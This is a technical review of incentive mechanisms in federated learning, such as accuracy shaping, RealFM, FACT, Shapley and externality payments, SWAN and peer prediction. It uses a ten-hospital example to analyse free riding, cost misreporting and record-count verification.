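When records cost 0.04 each, no hospital in the example would start collecting alone, and standard sharing doesn't reliably help. Under accuracy shaping, m* is zero, so a hospital gains slightly more than 0.04 in accuracy for every record it supplies, starting with the first. There is an equilibrium in which each hospital supplies about 20 records, for a total of 202 and an accuracy of 0.81.

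Karimireddy and colleagues simulated 10,000 clients facing a task that was too expensive for any of them alone. The total amount of data rose in proportion to the number of clients and fell as records became more expensive. The task's difficulty hardly affected the total, but it did change how many clients had to take part before collecting any data was worthwhile.

There is a second equilibrium in which nobody contributes. If the other nine hospitals supply nothing, the tenth can learn only from its own data, and the model would be worth less than the cost of the data. The theorem that accuracy shaping has a unique equilibrium therefore doesn't cover these tasks, as Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge in a later remark. They expect clients to avoid the second equilibrium because it leaves them worse off. But by their own result, because the hospitals would net nothing alone, they also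 net almost nothing when they supply 202 records, so they have little reason to care which equilibrium they reach. If they had shared the cost of 40 records instead, each would have netted 0.47.

Karimireddy and colleagues also suggest that the server commit to supplying some data itself. In this example, two records would be enough. One hospital would then do best to add seven or eight, which would give the others a reason to contribute too.

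### Unequal data and rising value

Karimireddy and colleagues assume that clients send their records to the server, that every record is equally useful to every client, and that each gain in accuracy is worth the same. *Towards Realistic Mechanisms That Incentivize Federated Participation and Contribution* (Bornstein, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) relaxes all three assumptions in a system called RealFM. Clients keep their records and tell the server only how many they will use. The same number of records can improve accuracy more for one client than for another, and clients can value a gain in accuracy more when the model is already accurate. Under one suggested formula, going from 98 to 99 per cent accuracy is worth about 50,000 times as much as going from 48 to 49.

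RealFM also pays clients for each record beyond m*. The payment covers part of the cost, so a smaller gain in accuracy makes another record worthwhile. If the ten hospitals received a payment worth 0.0004 for each extra record, accuracy would need to rise by only 0.0006 per record, and each hospital would supply about 379 records instead of 261, though it would still net only 0.65. RealFM pays clients a fixed share of what the finished model is worth to the server, so they don't know the rate per record when they decide how much to contribute.

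Bornstein and colleagues prove that RealFM has a unique equilibrium in which no client contributes less, or has a smaller net benefit, than it would alone. The proof requires the shared model to be at least as accurate as any model a client could train by itself. They acknowledge that this may be false for a client whose data are very unlike most other clients' data. For example, a children's hospital might already have a better model for children than the server could offer, so it would have no reason to contribute more.

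Tests of RealFM used 16 simulated clients and images of handwritten digits and small photographs. Some tests gave the clients different data, costs and ways of valuing accuracy. In some tests, clients contributed over 10,000 times as much data as under a federated version of Karimireddy and colleagues' rule. Very unequal data reduced RealFM's performance slightly.

The size of the difference probably depends more on how the clients value accuracy than on the rule. Bornstein and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the new way of valuing accuracy, and show that clients who value it this way also collect more data when they train alone. A fairer test would have clients value accuracy the same way under both rules. The tests also involve no real organisations deciding how much data to contribute.

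### Persuading clients to join

When clients have very different data, the server may struggle to offer all of them a model worth joining for. Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation*, simulated clients that take part in a round only if the shared model beats their own on data set aside for testing. With standard averaging, participation soon collapsed. Clients rejected the early shared models, which left the server with fewer updates and made the next model worse. Participation was below 12 per cent on all three image datasets.

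Their system, FedUCA, chooses the weights in the average to keep clients interested. The server tells each client how much weight its last update received. The client can then work out what the shared model would have been without that update, mix its own version back in at different weights, and test the accuracy of each result. It sends the server a curve that summarises the results, along with the lowest accuracy it will accept. The server looks for weights that come as close as possible to satisfying every client.

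It does this by generating several sets of weights and averaging them. If a client's accuracy rises and then falls as its weight increases, along a curve that always bends downwards, the average weight gives the client at least as much accuracy as the separate sets would on average. This margin helps keep clients from leaving. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, using five sets of weights instead of one raised participation from 29 to 53 per cent.

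Across the image datasets, FedUCA kept participation between 51 and 54 per cent. In one CIFAR-10 test, its model was 67 per cent accurate, compared with 17 per cent for standard averaging. Making every client take part in the first five rounds raised the accuracy of standard averaging to 48 per cent.

FedUCA gives clients a reason to join but not to put in more effort. Its clients don't choose how much data to collect, and Yashwanth and colleagues leave out computing costs and assume that clients report their curves and thresholds truthfully. If a hospital labelled 2,000 scans instead of 10,000, its own model would be weaker, so the shared model would probably beat it more easily. The hospital would then be easier to keep in FedUCA than one that labelled all 10,000. Even a client that refuses to take part receives the shared model, because it has to test the model before deciding.

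*Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* does address effort, but it predicts it more than it encourages it. In each round, clients adjust how much data they use in whichever direction raises their own net benefit, and the server adjusts their weights to match. The paper proves that under certain conditions these amounts settle at a Nash equilibrium while the model is still training. The method doesn't change the payoffs, so a client whose best choice is to contribute nothing ends up contributing nothing. In a test with five clients, three increased their data to their maximum and two reduced theirs to zero, for a total of 46,000 out of a possible 60,000 examples. The server still sends the current model to all five clients, including the two that contribute nothing.

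If there are several equilibria, the method can steer clients towards the one that scores best on a chosen measure of the group's welfare. The paper says the measure in this test rewards large total contributions. But the printed formula is a loss that grows with total contributions, and the method minimises it, which would favour smaller contributions.

### When the server gets the costs wrong

Accuracy shaping is very sensitive to underestimates of what a record costs. Suppose the server thinks each record costs the hospitals 0.0009 when it really costs 0.001, an error of 10 per cent. Beyond m*, the server then offers slightly more than 0.0009 in accuracy per record, which doesn't cover the cost. Every hospital stops at 100 records and gets only the model its own data would produce, so none of them benefits from collaborating.

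Overestimating the cost of a record is much safer than underestimating it. If the server's estimate is 0.0011, each hospital supplies about 245 records, the model's accuracy is 0.910, and each hospital nets 0.665. A server that is unsure should therefore choose a high estimate, since it would lose only a little data.

Hospitals can take advantage of this by exaggerating their costs. If one claims that a record costs it 0.002 while the others supply 261 each, it gets the full model for about 169 records and nets 0.741. Karimireddy and colleagues have a version for hidden costs, but it collects less data and gives some clients a worse model. Under RealFM, clients disclose both their costs and how they value accuracy, so they can misreport either.

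### Counting the records

In Karimireddy and colleagues' model, the server can count the records itself. RealFM relies on clients' own counts, and the survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) notes that clients can inflate them.

Under accuracy shaping, a hospital that overstates its record count gets a better model as well as more weight in the average. A hospital that collects one record and reports 261 gets a model with an accuracy of 0.909 and nets 0.908, which is 0.258 more than it would net as an honest member. When all ten hospitals supplied 100 records under standard practice, one could gain only 0.097 by free riding. Accuracy shaping therefore makes lying more tempting, because honest clients spend much more on data. Expulsion wouldn't deter lying, since an expelled hospital can train alone and net the same 0.65 as an honest member.

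The server could instead estimate each client's contribution from its effect on the model. *FedRandom* (Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State, 2026) notes that these estimates can change considerably with the method used to combine updates. If these estimates determined the reward, the model a hospital receives could depend on the choice of method, which has nothing to do with the hospital's data.

### Keeping the full model from leaking

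*A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) notes that models can be copied without limit, which makes them convenient rewards. But the hospitals can copy them too, so two of the ten could agree that one will supply 261 records and share its model with the other, which will supply none. Their combined net benefit would then rise from 1.30 to about 1.56.

A client may not need a partner, because it can keep a model it received during training, as an expelled client can. RealFM's algorithm worsens only the final model, so a hospital that trained on one record could ignore that model and use the copy from the last round. Accuracy shaping would then affect the hospital no more than standard practice does.

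To prevent this, the server has to limit what clients receive throughout training. *FedSAC* (Wen and Fan, 2024) does so by giving each client only part of the neural network, with more of the important neurons going to clients that contribute more. Wen and Fan argue that earlier methods, which mostly adjusted the updates each client received, failed to keep clients' models consistent and so lost accuracy. FedSAC beat those methods in both fairness and accuracy on three public datasets, but it doesn't stop a client that has earned a good model from passing it on.

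### Giving a hospital a worse model

Withholding a good diagnostic model harms patients who had no say in how many records their hospital supplied. A hospital that supplied 200 records would get a model with an accuracy of 0.85, even though a better one existed and could be copied for almost nothing.

How the server lowers the accuracy also matters. Adding noise might lower the average accuracy to 0.85 by ruining the model's ability to recognise one rare tumour. Training on fewer records seems safer because it produces an ordinary model whose weaknesses doctors can test for in the usual way, but the server has to train more models. A regulator might also want to approve each version separately.

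In theory, nobody receives these models, because every hospital supplies enough data to earn the full one, but this assumes that every hospital has enough to supply. A rural clinic with only 50 records would get a model with an accuracy of 0.667, no better than it could train alone. Under standard practice, it could have free ridden on another hospital's 100 records and got a model with an accuracy of 0.75. *Models of fairness in federated learning* (2021) points out that rewarding clients in proportion to their data treats the amount they contribute as under their control. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Fair yet Asymptotically Equal Collaborative Learning*, found that existing ways of rewarding contributions make the "rich get richer" and discourage clients with fewer resources from taking part.

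The server could ask each hospital for a share of its records instead of a fixed number. The clinic would then earn the full model with its 50 records. But a large hospital could claim to be a small one.

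## Can payments make contributing worthwhile, even if clients lie about their costs?

Payments between clients can remove the gain from free riding without any outside money. At the right payment rate, the ten hospitals would collect the amount of data that is best for the group, and each would net more than under accuracy shaping. But most payment rules reimburse clients for their data costs, so the server has to know those costs. Bornstein and colleagues designed FACT to make clients report their costs honestly, but under FACT only clients that believe their costs are typical have a reason to do so.

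### A payment that sums to zero

Suppose a hospital receives s for every record by which it exceeds the average of the other nine, and pays s for every record by which it falls short. A hospital with m records then receives

s × (m − the other hospitals' average).

The ten payments always add up to zero, because whenever a record earns one hospital an amount s, the other nine pay s/9 each. Murhekar and colleagues use a rule of this kind, but base it on what clients spend on data instead of how many records they supply.

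If s is 0.0009, a record that costs 0.001 to collect effectively costs a hospital only 0.0001. The hospitals therefore keep collecting until one more record would add only 0.0001 to the model's accuracy, which happens at 464 records. That total is also best for the group, because the last record is worth 0.0001 to each of the ten hospitals, or 0.001 altogether, which equals the cost of collecting it.

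If the hospitals split the work equally, each supplies about 46 records, no hospital pays another, and each nets 0.811. If one supplies nothing and the other nine make up the total, that hospital pays them 0.046 and still nets 0.811. At this payment rate, every hospital bears a tenth of the total cost of the data, whoever collects them, so one that supplies nothing is more like a customer than a free rider.

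The rule determines how many records the hospitals collect in total, but not how many each one collects, because each record costs the same however many a hospital has already collected. One hospital could collect all 464 records and receive 0.418 from the others, and it would do so if its costs were even slightly lower than theirs. Under standard practice, one hospital also collects all the records, but it collects only 100 and nobody pays it.

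The incentive is weak, however. If a hospital cuts its contribution from 46 records to none and the others don't react, its net payoff falls by only 0.0004. The payment barely offsets the gain from free riding, so a small cost that the server overlooked could make free riding more profitable.

In tests on handwritten digits and small photographs, Murhekar and colleagues found that payments led to higher welfare than standard averaging or the same training method without payments. They measured welfare with a family of averages, some of which give extra weight to the worst-off clients.

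Clients may have to wait a long time for the benefits. In *Pathwise Individual Rationality in Federated Learning*, Meghrazi, Parthasarathy and Perrault (2026) ran Murhekar and colleagues' rule with 30 simulated clients and kept a running total of what each had gained or lost compared with using a fully trained model of its own. After 200 rounds, between 79 and 100 per cent of clients had still lost more than they had gained. The comparison leaves out each client's cost of training its own model, so it makes the federation look worse than it is. It also counts a poor model in an early round as a loss, which matters only to clients that use the model during training.

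When Meghrazi and colleagues tightly limited what a client had to contribute while it was behind, contributions collapsed to zero in 56 of 57 runs, because the model never got the data it needed to improve. They had more success with a grace period, announced in advance, during which clients accept early losses. They also let each client adapt the last layer of the model to its own data. With very unequal data on CIFAR-10, clients did at least as well as they would have alone 88 per cent of the time after the grace period, compared with 14 per cent under the original rule.

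### Four targets for the same hospitals

The server can aim for more than 464 records by raising s. At about 0.000968, the total would be 1,000, the same as if each hospital collected as much as it would alone. At 0.0009925, the total would be about 2,608, the most that accuracy shaping can achieve. The table compares these targets with standard practice, assuming that all the hospitals have the same costs.

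| Target | Total records | Average per hospital | Accuracy | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard practice) | 100 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Highest joint net benefit | 464 | 46 | 0.857 | 0.811 |
| What each would collect alone | 1,000 | 100 | 0.887 | 0.787 |
| Most data | 2,608 | 261 | 0.911 | 0.65 |

Whether a mechanism eliminates free riding depends on the benchmark. A hospital that supplies 46 records is contributing exactly the amount that is best for the group, but that is less than half of what it would collect alone, and less than a fifth of what it should contribute if the goal is to collect the most data. Bornstein and colleagues, for example, use the amount each client would collect alone as their benchmark, which leaves the hospitals slightly worse off than they would be at the joint optimum.

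The best target depends partly on who else benefits from the model. Raising the target from 464 records to 1,000 costs the hospitals more than they gain, but it is worthwhile overall if a given improvement in accuracy is worth at least 81 per cent as much to a hospital's patients as to the hospital.

### Payments when clients' data differ

When some clients' data are more useful than others', paying per record wrongly rewards quantity instead of usefulness. Alkarmi and colleagues compare two payment rules that account for usefulness.

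The first, the Shapley rule, sets each payment so that a client's accuracy plus its payment equals its Shapley value, which counts the improvement to everyone's accuracy. If the ten hospitals used this rule, each would supply about 158 records, more than it would collect alone. The total would be 1,585, more than three times the best amount for the group, and each hospital would net only 0.741.

The second, called the Externality mechanism, comes from the economics of public goods. Each client gets back what it spent on data, then pays for all the data in the model, including its own. The price per record is the value to that client of one more record, so clients that benefit more from the data pay more. In the example of ten identical hospitals, each pays 0.0001 per record, or 0.046 for 464 records. The result is the same as with the zero-sum transfer.

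With unequal data, the Shapley rule can leave a client worse off than training alone. Suppose hospital A could reach an accuracy of 0.75 with its own data, 0.70 with only hospital B's, and 0.80 with both, while A's data are no use to B. Adding A's data raises A's accuracy by 0.75 if there are no other data, but by only 0.10 if B's data have already been added. A's Shapley value is the average of these two gains, 0.425. A would have to pay B the difference between 0.80 and 0.425, which is 0.375, for an improvement of only 0.05 over training alone. A would do better to leave, even if its data helped B a little.

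Alkarmi and colleagues prove that the Externality mechanism avoids this problem, provided that no client's data harm another client and each client's data are useful to at least three clients, including itself. The proof also assumes that clients contribute some, but not all, of their data. If a client's data do more harm than good to the others, the mechanism charges that client for the damage, and the client does better training alone. This outcome seems right for a client like a hospital whose records follow a different clinical protocol and make everyone else's model worse.

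As a trade-off, rewards no longer match contributions. In one example with three clients and unequal data, one client received 39 per cent more than its Shapley value and another received 20 per cent less.

Alkarmi and colleagues also trained real models on handwritten digits, with three clients that each had 400 images spread evenly across the ten digits. When images were cheap, the two rules gave similar results. When each image cost ten times as much, the Shapley rule produced slightly higher accuracy but lower total net benefit, and some clients would have been better off alone. This is surprising because they proved that the Shapley rule never leaves identical clients worse off. The proof's conditions may not have held, since contributions were still fluctuating during the test and real accuracy doesn't exactly follow the formula.

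Neither rule is easy to run. *Rewarding the Heroes* (2026) points out that calculating exact Shapley values means evaluating every possible group of clients, which becomes impractical with more than about 20. Ten hospitals can form 1,024 groups, counting the empty one, and twenty can form over a million. The Externality mechanism requires every client to propose a contribution and a price for every other client. Alkarmi and colleagues calculated the contributions that would maximise total net benefit, which the clients would reach according to the theory, but didn't simulate the exchange of proposals.

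### Selling the model to clients that don't train

A federation can also let clients buy the model openly. *Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called SWAN, in which each client can help train the model, buy it, or do without it. The buyers' payments fund rewards for the clients that train.

A client's reward is its training cost minus the price of the model. In effect, every client pays the same price, and those that train get their costs back. When the payments balance, the price is the total training cost divided by the number of clients, so the clients share the cost equally, as the ten hospitals do with the zero-sum transfer. A client nets the same amount whether it trains or buys the model. SWAN ties that amount to the group's total net benefit, so each client does best by choosing whichever option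 is better for the group.

Buying is useful partly because some clients shouldn't train. In the formula Li and colleagues use for the model's error, a client with little data can make the model worse. Suppose five clients with 300 images each are training, and clients with 50 images each start to join. The error rises as the first few join, then begins to fall. After ten have joined, it is still about 44 per cent higher than with the original five. However, the formula gives every client's model equal weight. If the server weighted clients by dataset size, small clients with similar data would do much less harm and probably help.

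Li and colleagues tested SWAN on 20 Raspberry Pi computers. In one set of tests on handwritten digits, total net benefit was 352 per cent higher than the best possible under a conventional system, and the platform spent 93 per cent less on incentives. On CIFAR-10 with unequal data, net benefit was 90 per cent higher and spending on incentives was 68 per cent lower.

The conventional system in this comparison gives the model only to clients that train, so much of the improvement may come from letting more clients use a model that costs nothing to copy. The size of the benefit also depends on the researchers' assumption that cutting the model's error by 1 per cent makes it about 17 per cent more valuable. They did not observe real organisations deciding whether to train or buy.

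SWAN doesn't deal with under-contribution, because a client that trains has to use all its data. Li and colleagues leave partial use to future work. The hospital that labels 2,000 scans instead of 10,000 could present itself as a smaller hospital.

### Why clients would lie about their costs

The Externality mechanism, SWAN, and Murhekar and colleagues' transfer all reimburse clients for what they spend. If the server relies on clients to report their costs, they have a reason to exaggerate.

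With ten hospitals, Murhekar and colleagues' rule pays a hospital 90 per cent of its reported cost for each record. If a hospital's true cost is 0.001 per record but it reports 0.002, it receives 0.0018 and makes a profit of 0.0008 per record, before counting any improvement in accuracy. It would collect as many records as it could, and the other nine hospitals would pay for them until they left. The hospital profits from the payments alone whenever it reports a cost above about 0.00111.

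A fixed payment per record doesn't require each hospital to report its costs, but the server still has to set the right rate. Suppose it sets the rate s at 0.0009, based on an estimated cost of 0.001 per record. If the actual cost is 0.0011, the hospitals collect 292 records instead of the ideal 436. If the actual cost is below 0.0009, every record is profitable and the hospitals will collect them without limit.

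The Shapley rule doesn't depend on costs, so clients have no cost report to falsify, but they collect too much data.

Procaccia and colleagues consider clients who lie about what kind of data they have, rather than about their costs. In their system, the server asks clients to describe their data, then works out a low-cost combination of contributions that gives everyone an accurate enough model. If Alice has to cover her own costs, she might misdescribe her cases so that Bob is assigned more of the labelling. The server prevents this by reimbursing each client's cost in full, plus or minus a fixed amount. Alice then doesn't mind how many cases she labels, so she gains nothing by misdescribing them.

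For two clients, Procaccia and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this is the only rule of its type that makes honesty the best choice. The payments generally don't add up to zero, so the project needs outside money, though the fixed amounts can recover some of it from the clients. The server also needs the cost of a label, which Procaccia and colleagues suggest it could get from an annotation contract or a posted price. If Alice reported the cost herself, full reimbursement would reward her for lying about it, even though it would stop her from lying about her cases.

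### What it costs to learn a client's costs

Suppose a server operator wants a hospital to label 1,000 scans. The operator knows that each scan costs the hospital either $2 or $5, but not which. If the operator offers $5 a scan, the hospital will accept in either case, but it will make a $3,000 profit if its cost is $2. Economists call this profit an information rent, because the hospital earns it by knowing something the operator doesn't.

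The server can reduce the rent by offering two contracts, one paying $2,000 for 400 scans and one paying $3,200 for 1,000 scans. A high-cost hospital takes the small contract and breaks even, since it would lose $1,800 on the large one. A low-cost hospital would make $1,200 on either contract, so a few dollars more is enough to persuade it to take the large one. The server learns the hospital's cost from its choice, and the rent falls from $3,000 to about $1,200. But the server gets only 400 scans if the hospital has high costs.

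Karimireddy and colleagues apply the same idea to accuracy shaping, where the server rewards clients with model accuracy instead of money. Suppose each record costs 0.001 for five of the ten hospitals and 0.002 for the other five, and the server knows only that a given hospital is equally likely to have either cost. If the server knew every hospital's cost, each high-cost hospital would supply about 167 records and receive the full model. But if the server offered the same terms based on reported costs, a low-cost hospital would report the high cost, because it could then get the same model for fewer records.

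To prevent this, the server makes the deal for high-cost hospitals less attractive. Each supplies only 78 records and receives a model with an accuracy of 0.728, compared with 0.90 for the full model. The total falls from about 2,120 records to 1,640. The low-cost hospitals earn no rent. If the server's estimated probability of low costs were below one in three, it might do better to leave the low-cost hospitals some rent and require more records from the high-cost ones.

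In both examples, the server has to know the two possible costs in advance. In practice, a hospital's costs could be anywhere in a wide range, and the server might have little information about how likely each value is.

### FACT's penalty for using too little data

Bornstein and colleagues designed FACT for clients whose costs are hidden. It combines a penalty for supplying too little data with a contest meant to make clients report their costs honestly.

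FACT defines a client's loss as the model's remaining error plus the cost of the client's data. A client that trains alone on m records has a loss of V/m + c·m, where V depends on the task. With V at 10 and c at 0.001, a hospital working alone minimizes its loss by collecting 100 records, which gives a loss of 0.2. If ten hospitals each supply 100 records, each hospital's loss falls to 0.11. If one of them supplies nothing while the other nine still supply 100 each, its loss is only 0.011.

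To stop this, the server requires each client to report its cost per record when it joins. The server calculates how many records a client with that cost would collect alone, then sets a penalty that grows with the square of the gap between the number of records the client collects and a target. Bornstein and colleagues choose the target and the size of the penalty so that the client's total loss is lowest when it collects exactly as many records as it would have alone.

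The target has to be higher than that amount. If it were 100, a hospital that supplied 99 records would pay almost nothing and still save the cost of one record, so it would supply fewer than 100. But with a higher target, honest clients must pay too. At one setting, the target for the ten hospitals is 191 records. A hospital that supplies its 100 pays 0.045, half of what it gained by joining, for a total loss of 0.155. If it supplies nothing, it pays 0.198 and its total loss is 0.210, slightly worse than training alone.

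The server can penalize small shortfalls more harshly, which brings the target closer to 100 and leaves honest clients paying almost nothing. A flat fine of 0.1 for supplying fewer than 100 records would have the same effect without charging honest clients, but a gradual penalty is more forgiving if a hospital misses the target by accident.

A client can avoid contributing its full share by exaggerating its costs. Suppose the server has chosen a setting that charges honest clients almost nothing. If a hospital reports a cost of 0.004 per record instead of 0.001, the server expects only 50 records from it. The hospital supplies those 50, so it appears to comply and pays almost no penalty. Its loss is about 0.061 instead of 0.11.

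### A contest won by the middle cost

FACT tries to prevent this lie with a contest. Before training, each client pays a fee equal to what the server calculates the client will gain by joining, after any penalty. After training, the server puts the clients into random groups of three. The client that reported the middle cost in each group wins about three times the average fee, and the other two win nothing. A client that exaggerates its costs risks reporting the highest cost in its group and winning nothing.

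The fee also offsets the penalty. The server calculates the fee after subtracting the penalty, so a client that pays 0.01 more in penalties pays 0.01 less in fees. Together, the two payments always equal what the client gained by joining. For a hospital that supplies 100 records, they total 0.09, raising its loss back to 0.2, the same as if it had trained alone. Its only remaining benefit from the federation is the chance of winning the prize.

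This is why clients supply as much data as they would alone. Each hospital's fee is calculated as if it had trained only on its own records, so a hospital that supplied ten would owe a total of 0.99. The penalty doesn't affect how much data a client supplies, because the client's fee falls by the amount of the penalty. It does make the prizes smaller, since the prize money comes only from the fees.

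Even with the largest prizes, honest clients face a gamble. A winning hospital would receive 0.243, but two out of three would get nothing. A hospital that disliked risk might not think the contest was worth joining.

### Which clients have a reason to be honest

To win, a client needs one rival with a lower cost and one with a higher cost. If a share F of clients have costs below the one it reports, its chance of winning is 2F(1 − F). This chance peaks at 50 per cent when the reported cost is the median. It falls to 18 per cent for a cost higher than 90 per cent of the others, and to zero for the highest cost.

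So a client does best to report its estimate of the median. Bornstein and colleagues' proof that honesty is best assumes that every client believes its own cost is equally likely to be above or below anyone else's. Such a client reports its true cost because it thinks that cost is the median, but a client that knows its costs are unusual has a reason to lie.

Their definition of truthfulness requires honesty to be each client's best choice whatever the others do, and FACT doesn't meet it. For example, if three hospitals have costs of $2, $3 and $5 per scan, the first loses if it reports its true cost but would win if it reported $4.

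Lying about costs does limited damage because the reported cost affects only a client's chance of winning. A hospital that misreports its cost still does best to supply about 100 records, since its payments depend on how many it uses. If every hospital reported the same guess at the median, the server would choose the winners at random and the total would still be about 1,000 records. By the paper's formulas, the server could get almost the same contributions by dividing each client's fee equally among the others, with no penalty, contest or cost reports. It would still need to know how many records each client used and how much the clients value accuracy.

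### Tests in which every client was typical

Bornstein and colleagues tested FACT with 16 clients, each with 3,125 photographs from CIFAR-10 or 3,750 handwritten digits. They set the cost per image so that a client training alone would choose to use exactly that many. FACT reduced the average loss by a factor of up to three on CIFAR-10 and up to four on the digits, compared with training alone. Clients did best when they reported their true costs, and did steadily worse the more they exaggerated or understated them.

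The researchers ran real training but simulated the contest. For each client, they drew rivals' costs from a bell curve centred on that client's true cost, then averaged the results of 100,000 trials. This made every client's cost the median, so honesty was bound to be the best choice. The tests confirm that the formula works for a client with a median cost, but they don't show what a client with unusual costs would do.

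The simulation also probably exaggerates the benefits, because an honest client at the centre of the bell curve wins half its contests, while only a third of clients can win in real groups of three. With 16 clients and a prize of three times the average fee, the simulated contest would pay out about 1.4 times as much as it collected.

The researchers also tested FACT on a more realistic problem, in which ten hospitals train a model to diagnose skin cancer from photographs. One hospital is small and finds it hard to collect more data, so it might exaggerate its costs to avoid contributing. FACT reduced the hospitals' average loss by nearly 66 per cent compared with training alone, and reporting costs honestly was again the best choice.

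But a small hospital that struggles to collect data probably knows that its costs are high. If they are the highest of the ten, it can never win the contest honestly and would do better to claim average costs, which is the opposite of the lie the contest was designed to prevent. The researchers also gave every hospital, including the small one, 801 photographs to train on.

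## Do incentive mechanisms make detection unnecessary?

Incentive mechanisms don't make detection unnecessary, because they can reward or penalise a client only for something the server can measure. A client that can improve the measurement without contributing more can still free ride. FACT, for example, doesn't require the cost of a hospital's records, but it does require the number of records the hospital used. Incentives do change how good the evidence has to be, because a server can set payments using a measurement that rises on average when a client contributes more, without reaching a correct verdict on every client.

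### What each mechanism measures

| What the server rewards or penalises | Mechanisms | How a client could get credit it hasn't earned |
|---|---|---|
| Number of records | Accuracy shaping, RealFM, FACT | Invent or copy records, or overstate how many it has |
| Spending or work | Murhekar and colleagues' transfers, SWAN, Zhang and Muhr's repeated calculations | Overstate its costs, or train properly on worthless records |
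| Effect on the model | Payments based on the Shapley value | Improve the model on the test data but not on real cases |

Karimireddy and colleagues, whose accuracy shaping relies on counting records, say that if privacy kept those records from the server, "we would have to also incorporate data verification into our mechanism design". Their proof that accuracy shaping stops free riding therefore assumes that the server already knows how many real records each client supplied, which isn't yet the case in most federations.

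Paying clients for how much their updates improve the model avoids the counting problem, because the server doesn't need to know how many records went into each update.

### Paying for improvement

Richardson, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings, in *Budget-bounded Incentives for Federated Learning*, propose paying each client for its influence, which is the amount by which its contribution reduces the model's error on a set of test data:

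influence = error without the contribution − error with it.

The server pays each client α times its influence, minus a tiny charge, with the same α for every client. A client that makes up data without looking at any real data expects an influence of zero, so it expects to lose the charge. Copying another client's data earns almost nothing because the model has already learned from that data. The total reduction in error limits total payments, so the server never pays repeatedly for the same data.

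In the ten-hospital example, the server could set α at 9, so that each hospital receives what its improvement is worth to the other nine. If the other nine supply 418 records and the tenth adds 46, accuracy rises from 0.852 to 0.857 and the tenth hospital earns 0.045. It nets 0.856, compared with 0.852 if it adds nothing. The hospitals therefore bring the total to 464 records, the best amount for the group, without anyone counting records. If they split the work equally, a membership fee of 0.045 each would cover the payments.

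The server does have to measure an improvement of half a percentage point, though. On 1,000 test scans, that is five scans.

The influence of each additional record also shrinks quickly as data accumulates. Richardson and colleagues note that many measures of error are proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of records. The influence of one more record is then proportional to 1/n², so doubling the data cuts it to a quarter. This gives clients a reason to contribute early instead of waiting for a better price, but makes payments depend heavily on who contributes first. If the ten hospitals joined one at a time with 100 records each, the first would raise accuracy by 0.75 and the tenth by 0.003.

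Ignoring the order causes a different problem. If two hospitals submit the same records and the server tests the model without each of them in turn, neither seems to matter, because the other's copy is still there. The hospital that did the work would then earn as little as the one that copied its records.

Richardson and colleagues prove that if the server has trustworthy test data, each client does best either to contribute real data honestly or to drop out, whatever the others do. With a large enough α, contributing is the better choice for all of them. But an α large enough to cover clients' costs may push the payments above what the model is worth to whoever is paying. The proof also assumes clients know nothing about the model, whereas in federated learning the server sends it to them every round.

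The guarantee is weaker when clients supply the test data. Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that it is a client's best choice if the others are honest, but not always if they aren't. If all the other clients invented data that fitted the same false pattern, an honest update would make the model score worse on the test data, so a client would do better to copy the pattern. In the simplest case, ignoring the cost of collecting data, honest reporting remains the best choice as long as less than half of the test data are false.

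The paper illustrates these payments with one regression model and includes no federated experiment. It also leaves open how to calculate influence privately in general, since a client must submit its contribution before the server can evaluate it.

### Comparing clients with one another

Without good test data, a server can still compare clients. Peer prediction is a way of paying people for reports that nobody can check. It scores each report against someone else's. *Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents* (Pang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to federated learning.

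They first measure how unbalanced a client's data are. For client k, δₖ is half the sum of the differences between its share of each label and a target share. If the target is half healthy scans and half tumours, and 90 per cent of a hospital's scans are healthy, δₖ is 0.4. The hospital can lower it by collecting more scans of tumours, which is what "effort" means in this model. The server then picks another client, j, at random and pays client k

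f(Q / (Φδₖ² + Φδⱼ² + Υ)).

Q sets the size of the payment, Φ and Υ are constants that depend on the training process, and f is an increasing function, such as a logarithm. The expression under Q is an upper limit on how much worse client k's model could perform than client j's.

However, the formula compares the clients' data, not the models they send. The server would have to know each client's mix of labels. A hospital with perfectly balanced scans could also earn the full payment while sending noise. Comparing the models' performance instead would create a different loophole. If two clients returned the received model unchanged, their performance would match perfectly, and a rule that pays more for a smaller gap would pay them the most.

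Richardson and colleagues also object that peer comparison pays for redundant data. If several clients submit the same data, they all agree with one another and all earn the full reward, so the total payment has no limit.

Pang and colleagues prove that their game has an equilibrium under certain conditions. They accept that nobody will take part if costs are too high, but say that no equilibrium includes free riding. Their argument relies on the equilibrium being unique, but they prove only that at least one exists.

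The paper's logarithmic payment can produce one equilibrium in which clients make an effort and another in which they don't. Suppose the task has ten equally common labels and each client starts with examples of only one, so δ is 0.9. Let Φ and Υ both be 300, which is within the ranges the paper gives, let Q be 1,000, and let each reduction of 0.1 in δ cost a client 0.07. The table shows one client's net payoff.

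| | Nobody else makes an effort | Everyone else lowers δ to 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| The client makes no effort | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| The client lowers δ to 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

Each client does best by doing what the others do. If nobody makes an effort, nobody has a reason to start, and the server still pays them all. Raising Q doesn't help, because the logarithm turns a larger Q into a bonus that clients get whether or not they make an effort.

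In experiments on four image datasets, Pang and colleagues found that models trained on less balanced data were less accurate. Clients' calculated net benefits under the logarithmic payment stayed roughly stable during training. A client that raised or lowered its effort while the others kept theirs the same did worse on average. These results fit an equilibrium in which clients make an effort, but they don't rule out another in which clients make none. The experiments also included no clients that faked their updates.

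### When privacy hides the scores

Sendros, Pavlidis and colleagues (2026), in *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning*, compared a graded payment scheme with a more private one. In both, the server scores each update from 0 to 100 by how closely its direction matches the average of all the updates, and a smart contract pays clients in tokens. The graded scheme publishes the scores and pays in proportion to them. In the private scheme, each client uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, to show that its score is at least 50 without revealing the score. Clients that pass and have committed the same resources get the same payment.

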